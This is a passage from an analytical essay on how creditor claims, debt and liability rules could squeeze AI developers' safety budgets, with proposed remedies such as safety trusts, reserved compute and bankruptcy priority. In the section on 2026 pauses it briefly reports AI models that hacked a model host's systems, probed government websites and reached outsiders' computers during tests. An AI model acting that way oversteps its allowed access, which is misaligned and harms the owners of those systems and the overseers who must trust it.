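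Banks therefore had good reason to subtract the likely clean-up cost before deciding how much to lend, and to ask about old wells they might once have ignored. Some producers found it harder to raise money. Trident Exploration shut down a few months later, leaving thousands of wells behind, and said the ruling had worsened its financial problems. But Trident had its own reasons to blame the court, and Alberta's producers were also struggling with low prices, so it would be unclear how much of any fall in lending after 2019 was due to Redwater.

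Trident's failure illustrates a drawback of putting clean-up first. If lenders refuse to finance a troubled company's recovery, the company may stop looking after its wells sooner, and there may be too little money left to clean them up, regardless of who is paid first.

### Liable lenders and compulsory bonds

In the United States, lenders have sometimes risked having to pay for a borrower's pollution. In United States v. Fleet Factors (1990), an appeals court ruled that a secured lender could be liable if it was involved enough to influence how the borrower handled its waste. Congress narrowed that risk in 1996. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, by Aymeric Bellon, found that borrowers polluted more when their lenders were less exposed to liability.

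That is the best evidence here that lenders can improve a company's conduct, and it is consistent with the injuries that followed broken covenants. Lenders generally do not pay for a borrower's workplace injuries, so they can push for spending cuts that cause them. When a borrower's pollution could cost lenders money, they had a reason to prevent it. But lower liability for lenders may also have made loans cheaper and let borrowers expand, so higher pollution alone does not prove that lenders had stopped checking.

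Texas tried a more direct approach in the early 2000s by requiring oil and gas producers to have financial backing, such as a bond, for the cost of plugging their wells. With a bond, an outside company promises to pay if the producer doesn't. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) uses the fact that the rule took effect at different times for different producers.

About 5% of producers left the industry almost immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Environmental results, including those for groundwater, improved sharply.

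The staggered timing gives clearer evidence of which producers left than of why the environment improved. Some of the improvement probably came from better producers replacing careless ones, rather than from careless producers reforming. That was still a success for Texas, which had many other companies able to run the wells, but it would be harder to repeat in an industry with only a few leading companies.

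### What carries over to AI

The liability findings are a better guide to the direction of the effect on AI developers than to its size. Owners take fewer precautions when they expect to escape the cost of harm, and more when they expect to pay it. Pollution studies from different decades support both parts of this prediction, which doesn't depend on anything specific to chemicals or oil. An AI developer that put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets would have much the same incentive to take fewer precautions as the parent companies that Bestfoods protected.

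The remedies carry over less well to AI, because harm from AI could exceed any company's assets. A clean-up under the main US programme for toxic sites cost $43 million on average, according to Akey and Appel, which many parent companies could afford. In the largest cases, the government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three went bankrupt, and the government recovered only a fraction of the money. Even if victims of an AI accident ranked ahead of lenders, they could collect only what the developer had. Bonds and lender liability are therefore more promising for moderate accidents than for catastrophes.

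AI also has too few past accidents for anyone to repeat these studies. Rose had 30 years of data and nearly 1,000 airline accidents, and still could not tell for certain whether profits mattered more at small airlines than at large ones. The shortage of AI accidents also leaves insurers and lenders with little data for pricing a developer's carelessness. Studies of AI will have to look at precautions, such as staff, computing time and completed tests, as Akey and Appel did with pollution controls.

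Safety research also differs from most factory safety in who benefits. A company that replaces a worn cable keeps most of the benefit, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that the benefits of AI safety research spill over to other developers. A developer short of money might therefore cut safety research even more readily than a manufacturer cuts maintenance.

For now, though, the findings about cash shortages do not apply to Anthropic, which has large reserves of cash and unused credit. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at large airlines, and the effects Cohn and Wardlaw found were strongest at indebted companies. Both results suggest that a modest royalty would have little effect on the safety budget of a developer with such reserves. The findings about cash shortages are more relevant to a smaller developer that has borrowed against its chips and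 has only a few months of savings.

No figure from these studies can be applied directly to a safety budget. For example, the 8% figure from Cohn and Wardlaw can't be used to estimate how much a new claim on revenue would cut AI safety spending, because the study measured injuries, not spending. Its cash estimates also refer to a change equal to 14.6% of a company's assets, which for a developer with $200 billion of assets would be a loss of $29 billion in a year.

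The mining study probably comes closest to the situation of the leading AI developers today. These developers have plenty of money and more customers than they can serve, so spending another month on tests costs them a great deal in lost sales. A revenue share would slightly reduce that pressure, because the claimant would bear part of the loss. While the boom lasts, the prospect of losing sales is likely to threaten safety more than creditors do. If a developer's growth stopped while its long-term contracts still had years to run, its position would become much more like that of the indebted companies whose workers got hurt.

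## What AI developers' own records show

Few AI developers publish how much they spend on safety work, and without that figure one can't judge whether creditors' claims are already limiting the work. Anthropic has published more than most, in its share-sale filing and in a September 2026 blog post about the pace of its research, but its figures leave out most of what an outsider would need to make that judgment.

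### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic used 6% of its research and development compute for safety in one week of July. This count is cautious because Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carries out itself, the safety share was 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* combines the two figures into a range of 6–12% of the company's computing resources. But both figures exclude the computers that serve customers, so neither is a share of Anthropic's total compute.

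Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If safety research took about 4% of that, as the July figure and the company's accounts suggest, it used around $400 million of compute that quarter. This estimate could be well off because it applies one week's share to the whole quarter.

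Later figures will also need careful interpretation, because the total safety share can rise without anyone giving safety a higher priority. If AI did a quarter of the research, measured by compute, and 12% of that went to safety, the other three-quarters must have had a safety share of 4% to give the 6% total. If AI's part grew to half and neither rate changed, the total would rise to 8%.

Compute is also an incomplete measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise, as Anthropic acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi, but that total doesn't show how many work on safety. Outside estimates don't show this either. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, and could not separate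 Anthropic's staff costs from the rest.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The company also said it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, as quoted in Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. Investors can't easily check that belief without knowing what the safety work costs.

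One cost of stricter rules is the revenue lost from blocked customers. In its public filing, Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its terms, according to The Indian Express. On revenue of $33 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Much of it may have little to do with public safety, since these customers probably include rival labs that train their own models on Claude's answers, according to Mint. Still, a developer struggling to pay its suppliers would have a reason to delay blocking customers who misuse its models.

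OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. According to The Business Times, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and it described six cases. Those reports can help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's precautions work, but they don't show how many people or chips it assigns to the precautions.

### Cash now and bills later

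At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for the compute for safety research for about 80 years at the rate estimated above. A shortage of cash therefore can't explain any cut in that research today.

Most of this money came from financing rather than sales. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had only $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, and Zvi puts the cash its business generated in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. The balance is good evidence that investors were willing to fund the company in early 2026, but weaker evidence that it could pay its future bills if they stopped funding it.

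Those bills are several times larger than the cash. About half of the $900.9 billion in commitments is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint. With $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, about $380 billion remains for the following three and a quarter years, or roughly $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, which would not cover bills of that size even if the company had no staff to pay.

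Anthropic's customers can also cut their spending much more easily than Anthropic can cut its own. The Indian Express reports that around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude. If those customers halved their use, revenue would fall within weeks, but Anthropic's take-or-pay bills would stay the same.

Anthropic plainly has enough cash to pay for its safety team next year. Whether a royalty or another senior claim would be harmless in 2029 depends on the company's commitments and on how fast its revenue is growing.

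### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A safety team can lose its compute long before the developer has trouble paying creditors. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing compute, spread over four years, to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

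The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed quantity of compute at a fast-growing company. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and tripled its total every year, it would have had 900 by 2025, and the promised 20 units would have been about 2% of the total. According to Fortune, it was also unclear how much the team should get each year. OpenAI could have delivered almost nothing for three years and still claimed it would catch up in the fourth. The four years run until July 2027, but the team that was to use the compute no longer exists.

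Leike's complaint was about products, not creditors. Microsoft was already entitled to part of OpenAI's revenue, which may have added to the pressure to sell more. But OpenAI had too few chips and millions of new users, which was reason enough to favour products even without Microsoft's claim. The episode is better evidence that unenforceable promises are weak than that senior claims weaken them.

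### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 both companies slowed some work for safety reasons while they owed large sums for compute. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

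After similar trouble, Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises. Four of its models had gained access to outsiders' real computer systems during security exercises because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Separately, the company delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, The Indian Express reports.

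Two weeks of SpaceX's fee came to less than $600 million at the earlier rate of $1.25 billion a month, and cost about $1.4 billion at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic expects full capacity only in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), so the summer pauses cost less than the full-rate amount.

Anthropic owes the fee whether it trains a model, tests one or leaves the machines idle, and a pause in training frees those machines for other work, so neither sum is the price of a pause. IFP, a US think tank, defines "pacing" as moving resources away from the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research, either to customers and new applications or to research that makes AI safer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from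 66% of a company's compute to 20%, with 51% going to customers and 29% to everything else.

The real cost of a delay is the revenue a developer loses because its next model arrives late. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a month, a two-week delay costs about $920 million. If the developer meanwhile uses half of the idle machines to serve customers who pay $600 million, the net cost falls to $320 million, not counting the extra costs of serving them. A developer that loses its lead to a competitor could lose far more revenue, and for much longer than two weeks.

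Not all creditors would object to such a pause. A supplier that needs only this month's payment might welcome a switch from training to serving customers. Shareholders, and creditors owed payments in the 2030s, have more reason to object because they depend on future models.

Two developers paused some work despite large fixed bills. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic had enough cash to pay its whole compute bill for more than three years at the third-quarter rate. The pauses also protected the companies themselves. Shareholders lose if someone steals a model, and a developer whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. Neither pause shows whether a developer short of money would delay a release purely to protect strangers.

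Anthropic as a whole did not slow down either. METR, a research group that Anthropic invited to examine internal data and interview staff, concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as models become more capable, used to commit it to a much more expensive kind of pause. Anthropic would stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. A new version of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

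Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping its model training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Critics can reasonably reply that every developer could make the same argument, and then none would ever stop.

Its later statements are consistent with this. In Zvi's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic will on its own initiative let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow frontier AI development only if the rest of the industry does too.

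The timing also makes it unlikely that Anthropic's biggest suppliers forced the change. Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month, and it did not sign its $110 billion agreement with Amazon until April or its first agreement with SpaceX until May. Managers who expected to sign such large contracts might still have wanted to drop a promise that could leave them paying for machines they had agreed not to use for training. That would be a kind of creditor effect, even though the creditors had not yet signed. Anthropic's stated reason is a simpler explanation, and it fits what was happening in the industry.

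### Telling competition from creditors

Competition and debt can lead to the same decision. A developer may skip a month of tests because it fears losing customers to a rival or because it needs the revenue for a rent payment, and often both will be true. Large fixed bills also make competition more threatening, because a developer that has them is less likely to survive a bad year.

The best way to separate the effects of competition and debt is to compare developers that face the same rivals but owe different amounts. Google, for example, has enormous profits from advertising, while a smaller developer may have pledged its chips to lenders. If both cut safety research after a rival released a strong model, competition is the more likely cause. If only the indebted developer cut it, debt is a better explanation, though differences in management could still explain the difference.

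The timing of cuts can also help show whether competition or creditors caused them. Cuts caused by competition should cluster around rivals' releases. Those caused by creditors should come before large payments, after a broken loan condition, or when a lender refuses to renew a loan. If a developer restored its safety budget soon after raising money, while its rivals were as strong as before, that would be especially good evidence that creditors caused the cut.

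A document could settle the matter more directly, such as a loan agreement that limits research spending, a lender's written demand for cuts, or minutes of a board meeting at which managers cancelled safety tests to save money for rent. None of the episodes described above comes with such a document. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team looks like an internal contest for chips, the pauses followed security failures or fears of theft, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for changing its policy.

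Published figures do not yet allow the statistical comparisons. One week of data from one developer cannot show a rise or a fall, and a change in safety's share would be easy to misread. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If research compute grew from 100 units to 400 while safety's share fell from 6% to 3%, compute for safety research would still double, from 6 units to 12.

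Staff numbers will also be hard to interpret. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. A smaller safety team could therefore mean that managers cut the budget or that Claude took over some of the work. The company also warns that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine the research it was helping with.

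A fall in the number of safety tests can also be misleading, because a developer may stop tests for safety reasons rather than to pay a lender. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests in 2026 because the tests themselves had become dangerous.

Better records are technically possible. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the outside evaluators the company plans to bring in will monitor figures such as the split of compute. These evaluators could also check whether a company has started to count ordinary engineering as safety work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making that check easier by having companies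 publish nearly all the code and results that their safety compute produces.

Even good auditors may be unable to measure compute use precisely. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic system of compute records would be too easy to cheat, and that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would be larger than the amount Anthropic uses for all its safety research. Such an audit could confirm that a developer had stopped most of its capability research but miss the loss of half its safety research.

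Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly. A figure for July 2027 would allow a first comparison with July 2026, after a year in which the company has to pay tens of billions of dollars for compute. To be of much use, the new figure would have to cover more than one week, use the same definition of safety, and give the amount of compute as well as the percentage.

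## Terms that would protect safety spending

Better measurements could reveal that a developer had cut its safety research, but they would not restore the funding. Protecting the budget requires a contract or a law, and the right terms depend on why the budget is at risk. A cash reserve helps fund safety research when revenue falls, but it does little when a developer has plenty of cash and underspends because it expects other people to bear the cost of an accident.

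| Problem | Remedy | Basis | Who bears the cost first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bills use up the cash when revenue falls | A safety reserve paid before the revenue share | Analogy with nuclear plants | The holder of the revenue share |
| Managers give safety's chips to other teams | Reserved compute | OpenAI made a non-binding pledge in 2023 | Customers and capability research |
| Owners refuse work that mostly benefits lenders | A loan condition that sets minimum safety spending | Analogy with aircraft leases | Owners |
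| A developer cannot afford to delay a release | A right to defer payments | Analogy with hurricane clauses in government bonds | Suppliers and their lenders |
| Owners and lenders escape the cost of harm | Higher rank for injured people | Exists in shipping | Lenders |
| The same | Compulsory insurance | Proposed for AI, exists for nuclear plants | Developers |
| The same | Minimum capital | Exists for banks | Owners |
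| The same | Lender liability | Analogy with toxic waste | Lenders |
| Nobody pays to guard a failed developer's models | Case-cost status for security | Analogy with hospital records | Unsecured creditors |

Where the table gives an analogy, the AI version is an inference from another industry, not a published proposal.

### Paying for safety before the revenue share

The developer that expected $10 billion of revenue lost its whole safety budget when revenue fell to $9 billion, partly because an investor took 20% before anyone else was paid. A contract could instead require the developer to pay $500 million for safety first, then its rent and other costs, and then give the investor what was left, up to its 20%. The developer would owe the investor any shortfall later, with interest.

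| $ billions | Due | Paid | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | | | 9.0 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Rent | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Other costs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Revenue share | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

The investor waits for the other $800 million. On these terms, the developer can pay for safety in full unless revenue falls below $8 billion, which is 20% under plan.

The investor will want a higher percentage in return, and the postponed debt can itself become a problem. At 9% interest, $800 million grows to $872 million in a year. Because the original budget had nothing to spare, revenue would have to reach about $11.1 billion the next year to pay off that balance and cover the year's other expenses. If revenue stayed at $9 billion, the balance would be about $2.6 billion by the end of the third year. The contract should therefore limit the balance, perhaps by converting anything unpaid after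 two years into shares.

An investor could fairly object that managers might pad "other costs" to avoid ever paying the investor. Film studios are notorious for deducting so many costs that a writer's share of net profit comes to nothing. The contract can address this by capping, in dollars, the costs that rank ahead of the investor. If the cap is $8 billion, spending more than that does not reduce what the developer owes that year.

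Relabelling ordinary work as safety is harder to prevent. A developer could meet a $500 million requirement with $200 million of safety work and $300 million of relabelled product engineering. An outside evaluator should approve the list of projects in advance and exclude anything the developer would do anyway to sell its product. Anthropic's counting rule, which treats work as capability research if it advances safety and capability equally, would be a sensible default for borderline projects.

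### Keeping a reserve out of a bankruptcy

Changing the order of payment protects safety spending only while revenue is coming in. To pay for safety after a collapse, a developer has to save money beforehand, but creditors can seize savings held in its own bank accounts, presumably even if an account is labelled "safety". Creditors of Builder.ai seized most of the cash in the company's accounts before it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). That left the company with $5 million. When the chief executive tried to move money from an account in Singapore to pay wages, creditors seized that too, according to The Deep Dive's *The Fall of Builder.ai*, which cites the Financial Times.

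A bankruptcy filing would have stopped the seizures, but it would not have preserved the account for safety work. Almost everything a company owns when it files becomes part of the bankruptcy estate, the pool of property available to pay creditors (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The reserve therefore has to belong to someone other than the company.

A developer could put the money in an irrevocable trust, whose trustee may spend it only on listed safety work. Several details decide whether the trust would survive a challenge:

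- If the developer can take the money back whenever it likes, its creditors can probably reach it too.
- A court can reverse a gift made by an insolvent company, usually for two years afterwards under federal law and about four under most state laws, so the developer should pay in while it is healthy.
- A lender with a claim on the developer's cash must release the money first.
- Someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, needs the right to sue if the trustee misuses it.

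Chips are harder to set aside than cash. If a developer transfers chips to a separate company that borrows against them, and the developer then goes bankrupt, a court may treat the transfer as a disguised loan and include the chips in the developer's bankruptcy estate. Compute Law Blog warns of this risk in data-centre financing.

US nuclear plants have used separate trusts for decades. Dismantling a reactor costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest bills come after the plant has stopped earning money. Most owners therefore pay into a trust that they do not control and that can pay only for permitted decommissioning costs. The trusts can still lose money on their investments. After the 2008 market crash, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up shortfalls. A safety reserve should hold cash and government bonds, and certainly not the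 developer's own shares.

Safety research differs from dismantling a reactor because it has no end point that inspectors can confirm. A reserve therefore suits jobs that a developer can list and price in advance, such as guarding model weights for a year, finishing tests already under way and keeping records that injured people may need in court.

Owners bear the cost of a reserve, since they could have used the money elsewhere. A developer might reasonably argue that $500 million would do more good in this year's research than in government bonds. That is a good argument against a large reserve, but a much weaker one against a reserve big enough to pay for a safe shutdown. Paying in early also helps. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its commitments to suppliers remain. A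 developer that waits for a slump may therefore have nothing left to save.

### Reserving computers for safety

A cash reserve won't secure compute for safety work if nobody will rent out chips. A contract could therefore give the safety team a set number of chips of a named type and bar managers from reassigning them without an outside evaluator's consent.

The minimum compute for safety should be a fixed quantity or a percentage of the developer's total, whichever is larger. OpenAI's 20% pledge covered a fixed quantity, which would have become a small share of the company's compute as it grew rapidly. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute promises safety 4 units or 4% of the total, whichever is larger. Safety would get 16 units if the total grew to 400, and would still get 4 if it shrank to 80.

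Customers and capability researchers give up the chips reserved for safety work. To avoid waste, the contract could let them borrow idle chips and return them within a day. Managers may object that they need every chip in an emergency, such as to repair a security flaw. The evaluator could allow them to use the reserved chips then, if safety researchers got the time back later.

A developer could meet the minimum with its oldest chips, or use the reserved chips for routine product tests. A physically separate cluster would make either easier to catch, because auditors can check which jobs ran on a few thousand named machines even if they cannot precisely measure a whole company's compute.

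A safety trust could also rent machines directly, under a contract the supplier cannot end at will, instead of relying on the developer's contract. SpaceX, for example, will be able to end its agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so chips reserved under that agreement would then be secure for only about three months at a time. If the trust signed its own contract, a bankrupt developer could not reject it, and the supplier would have no right to suspend the trust's service because the developer had missed a payment. The trust should pay monthly, because if it paid years ahead and the supplier failed, it would become an unsecured creditor.

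### Minimum safety spending in a loan

Owners of a heavily indebted developer may refuse to pay for safety work that mainly protects its lenders. The lenders can require this spending when they make the loan, for example by setting a minimum of $125 million a quarter for approved safety projects. A spending minimum is much easier to check than a general ban on bad investment decisions, though it cannot ensure that the developer spends the money well.

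Many aircraft leases include a similar term. The airline pays the plane's owner a sum for every hour flown, and the owner returns the money when the airline carries out major maintenance. An airline short of cash then has less to gain by putting off an engine overhaul.

The usual penalty for breaking a loan term, early repayment of the whole loan, could bankrupt the developer and end its safety programme. A slightly higher interest rate may be too weak. An extra quarter of a percentage point on a $10 billion loan costs $25 million a year, so a developer that could save $100 million by cutting safety would choose to pay it. A better penalty would require the developer to pay the full shortfall in safety spending into a safety trust, and ban dividends and share buybacks until it had done so.

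Lenders can also waive their own conditions. A lender worried about next month's payment might let the developer cut safety spending just when the condition matters. The contract could require a regulator or the safety trust to approve any waiver. An outside veto over the whole loan could make it harder to rescue a failing borrower, as lenders will point out, so the veto should cover only the safety condition and expire if the developer stops operating its models.

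This remedy depends on lenders who have something to lose, such as the junior lenders on Anthropic's chips.

### Deferring payments during a safety pause

In June 2026 Anthropic said that everyone would benefit if developers could "slow or temporarily pause" their most advanced work, as quoted by R&D World. Its suppliers have made few matching promises. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its $475 billion of computing agreements, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

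A pause clause would let a developer put off some of its rent, with interest, for perhaps 60 days. Deferring one month's full $3.1 billion fee to SpaceX for a year at 9% interest would cost Anthropic $279 million. The clause would also have to state that deferral is not a default, since a default on one contract often lets other creditors demand early repayment. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic already warns that slower growth could raise the risk of defaults under its financing agreements.

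Some government bonds contain a hurricane clause, which lets a country postpone payments after a severe storm. Grenada used one after Hurricane Beryl in 2024. A similar clause could let an AI developer postpone payments when it pauses training for safety reasons. Unlike a country hit by a hurricane, however, a developer decides for itself when to pause, so one that was short of cash might claim a safety problem to delay payment. An outside evaluator or regulator should therefore have to certify the danger, and the developer should have to stop the training in question and pay no dividends while it postpones payments.

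Suppliers have a serious objection, because many of them have borrowed too. The company that leases Broadcom's chips to Anthropic uses the rent to repay its own lenders, so two months without rent could put it in default unless someone lends the missing money.

Anthropic already has part of such an arrangement because it can issue notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. Adapting those notes would be simpler than rewriting the leases. For example, Broadcom could agree not to raise the interest rate if a certified pause caused Anthropic to miss its revenue conditions.

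A pause clause that defers rent makes a delay of a few weeks more affordable but does much less for a long one, because it does not replace lost sales. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Not all customers would leave if the next model came six months late, especially if rivals paused too, but the lost revenue could easily exceed the postponed rent.

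### Ranking injured people higher

Lenders and owners may ignore harm to strangers if the victims' claims rank too low to affect them. Congress could amend the Bankruptcy Code to put people injured by AI systems ahead of other unsecured creditors, or ahead of secured lenders too. The legal scholar David Leebron argued in 1991 that accident victims should rank above a company's lenders in any industry.

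Shipping law already does something like this. In the United States, someone injured by a ship's negligence can have a claim on the ship itself that ranks ahead of its mortgage. Encouragingly, banks have responded to this lower rank by requiring shipowners to carry liability insurance rather than by refusing to lend. Much of that insurance comes from mutual insurers that the shipowners own.

Lenders would charge AI developers for the extra risk of being paid after accident victims. Suppose a developer owes $80 billion on chips worth $80 billion, has no other assets, and has a 4% chance each year of an accident whose damages exceed everything it owns. The next table shows how the cost changes with the amount victims can claim before lenders are paid.

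| Victims rank first for | Lender's average loss a year | Extra interest, roughly | Lender's saving if a precaution halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.5 points | $0.2 billion |
| $40 billion | $1.6 billion | 2 points | $0.8 billion |
| $80 billion | $3.2 billion | 4 points | $1.6 billion |

A limited priority keeps credit affordable but gives the lender less reason to insist on precautions. A legislature has to make that trade-off, but it could start with a low limit and raise it as insurers learn to cover the risk.

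Developers could escape the rule by leasing chips, because ranking victims first in a developer's bankruptcy gives them no claim on chips that another company owns. Leases make up well over half of Anthropic's commitments, so this is a large gap. A law could attach victims' claims to the chips themselves, as a claim on a ship can follow the ship even when its operator does not own it. Chip owners would object that they do not control what a model does, but a bank with a mortgage on a ship does not control the ship either, and it protects itself by requiring insurance.

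### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the riskiest. But an insured developer also has less to lose from an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that which effect is stronger depends on how the law is designed, and describes one design that would probably achieve little and another that could make AI safer.

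| | Probably achieves little | Could improve safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers with the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small accidents | Named catastrophes, including some that insurers usually exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A highly rated insurer that no single developer owns |

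Insurers often enter a new market by selling small policies and using the resulting claims to work out the right price. If they stood to lose $2 billion in a rare disaster, they would have to study the danger first. Without the ban on using its own insurance subsidiary, a developer would only be moving money from one part of the company to another, and no outsider would check its precautions.

Based on conversations with insurers, the paper predicts that few would voluntarily offer much more than $500 million of this cover. It proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and fund research that no member would pay for alone. If $100 million of research cut each developer's chance of a $2 billion claim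 by 2 percentage points, expected claims would fall by $40 million at one developer but by $200 million across five.

Nuclear insurance gives the idea some support. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. The paper also recommends strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to judge care by the industry's usual practice, so a single insurer could save money by keeping that practice undemanding.

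Critics doubt that anyone can price such new and fast-changing risks. The paper replies that insurers can require specific precautions, as cyber insurers do with two-step login, and can base a rough price on the size of the business. Requiring precautions is much the better answer, because a price based only on size doesn't reward a developer for being more careful than a rival of the same size. Such a price might still discourage both from expanding too fast. Members of a mutual might also agree to be lenient with one another, so a regulator should see the mutual's inspection reports. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI underwriting company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from a mandate.

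A law could instead require minimum capital, as banking law does. A developer might have to hold $20 billion more in assets than it owes, with none of that $20 billion pledged to lenders. This would leave more for victims and stop owners from borrowing against everything and paying themselves the proceeds. The paper expresses doubt that the rule would do much more, or that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The rule would barely affect Anthropic, which held more than five times that much in cash and equivalents at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Regulators would need to check throughout the year, or a developer could move assets in just before each test.

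### Making lenders liable

A government could also make large lenders pay for part of the harm a developer causes. The US rule for toxic waste tied a lender's liability to its influence over the borrower, so a lender could protect itself by not monitoring the borrower.

An AI rule could make lenders liable on any loan above, say, $1 billion, and reduce their liability if they commission an independent safety review and act on it. Banks would not need to understand AI models themselves. They already hire independent engineers to check the plans for power stations before they lend.

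If a lender's liability were limited to the amount of the loan and the chance of an accident were 1% each year, the lender would want about one extra percentage point of interest. Some lenders would try to avoid liability by lending through a company with few assets or by selling the loan to thousands of bondholders. The law could address the first method by requiring the lending company to carry insurance. Selling the loan is harder to address because a pension fund with a tiny part of a bond cannot inspect the borrower, so the bank that arranged the deal should probably remain liable.

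### Paying to secure model weights

The cost of guarding dangerous weights already has a reasonable chance of counting as a cost of a bankruptcy case, but a safety team should not have to depend on how a judge reads a case about toxic oil. Congress could amend section 503 of the Bankruptcy Code to make the necessary cost of securing or deleting such weights a cost of the case, and forbid a developer to abandon them without a regulator's consent. Congress has done much the same for patient records, making the cost of disposing of them properly a cost of the case when a health-care business closes in bankruptcy.

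Unsecured creditors would bear most of the expense. They would worry mainly about paying for guards indefinitely, which a deadline could prevent. The developer might get six months to find a buyer with adequate security. If it found none, it would have to delete the weights, except for a copy kept as evidence. Baker Donelson notes that transferring an AI company's assets may require consent or regulatory clearance, so the court should be able to extend the deadline while a real buyer waits for approval.

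Giving security costs a higher rank in bankruptcy can cover maintaining good security, but not building it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have made no public commitment to secure their weights, and closing the gaps would take substantial spending on hardware, software, staff and buildings. A bankrupt company could not close them in a few weeks. Managers might also avoid the rule by declaring a model harmless, so the regulator should be able to order a test. If lenders have claims on all the assets, even the costs of the bankruptcy case may go unpaid, and a safety trust would then be the only private money available.

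### Harm too large for any fund

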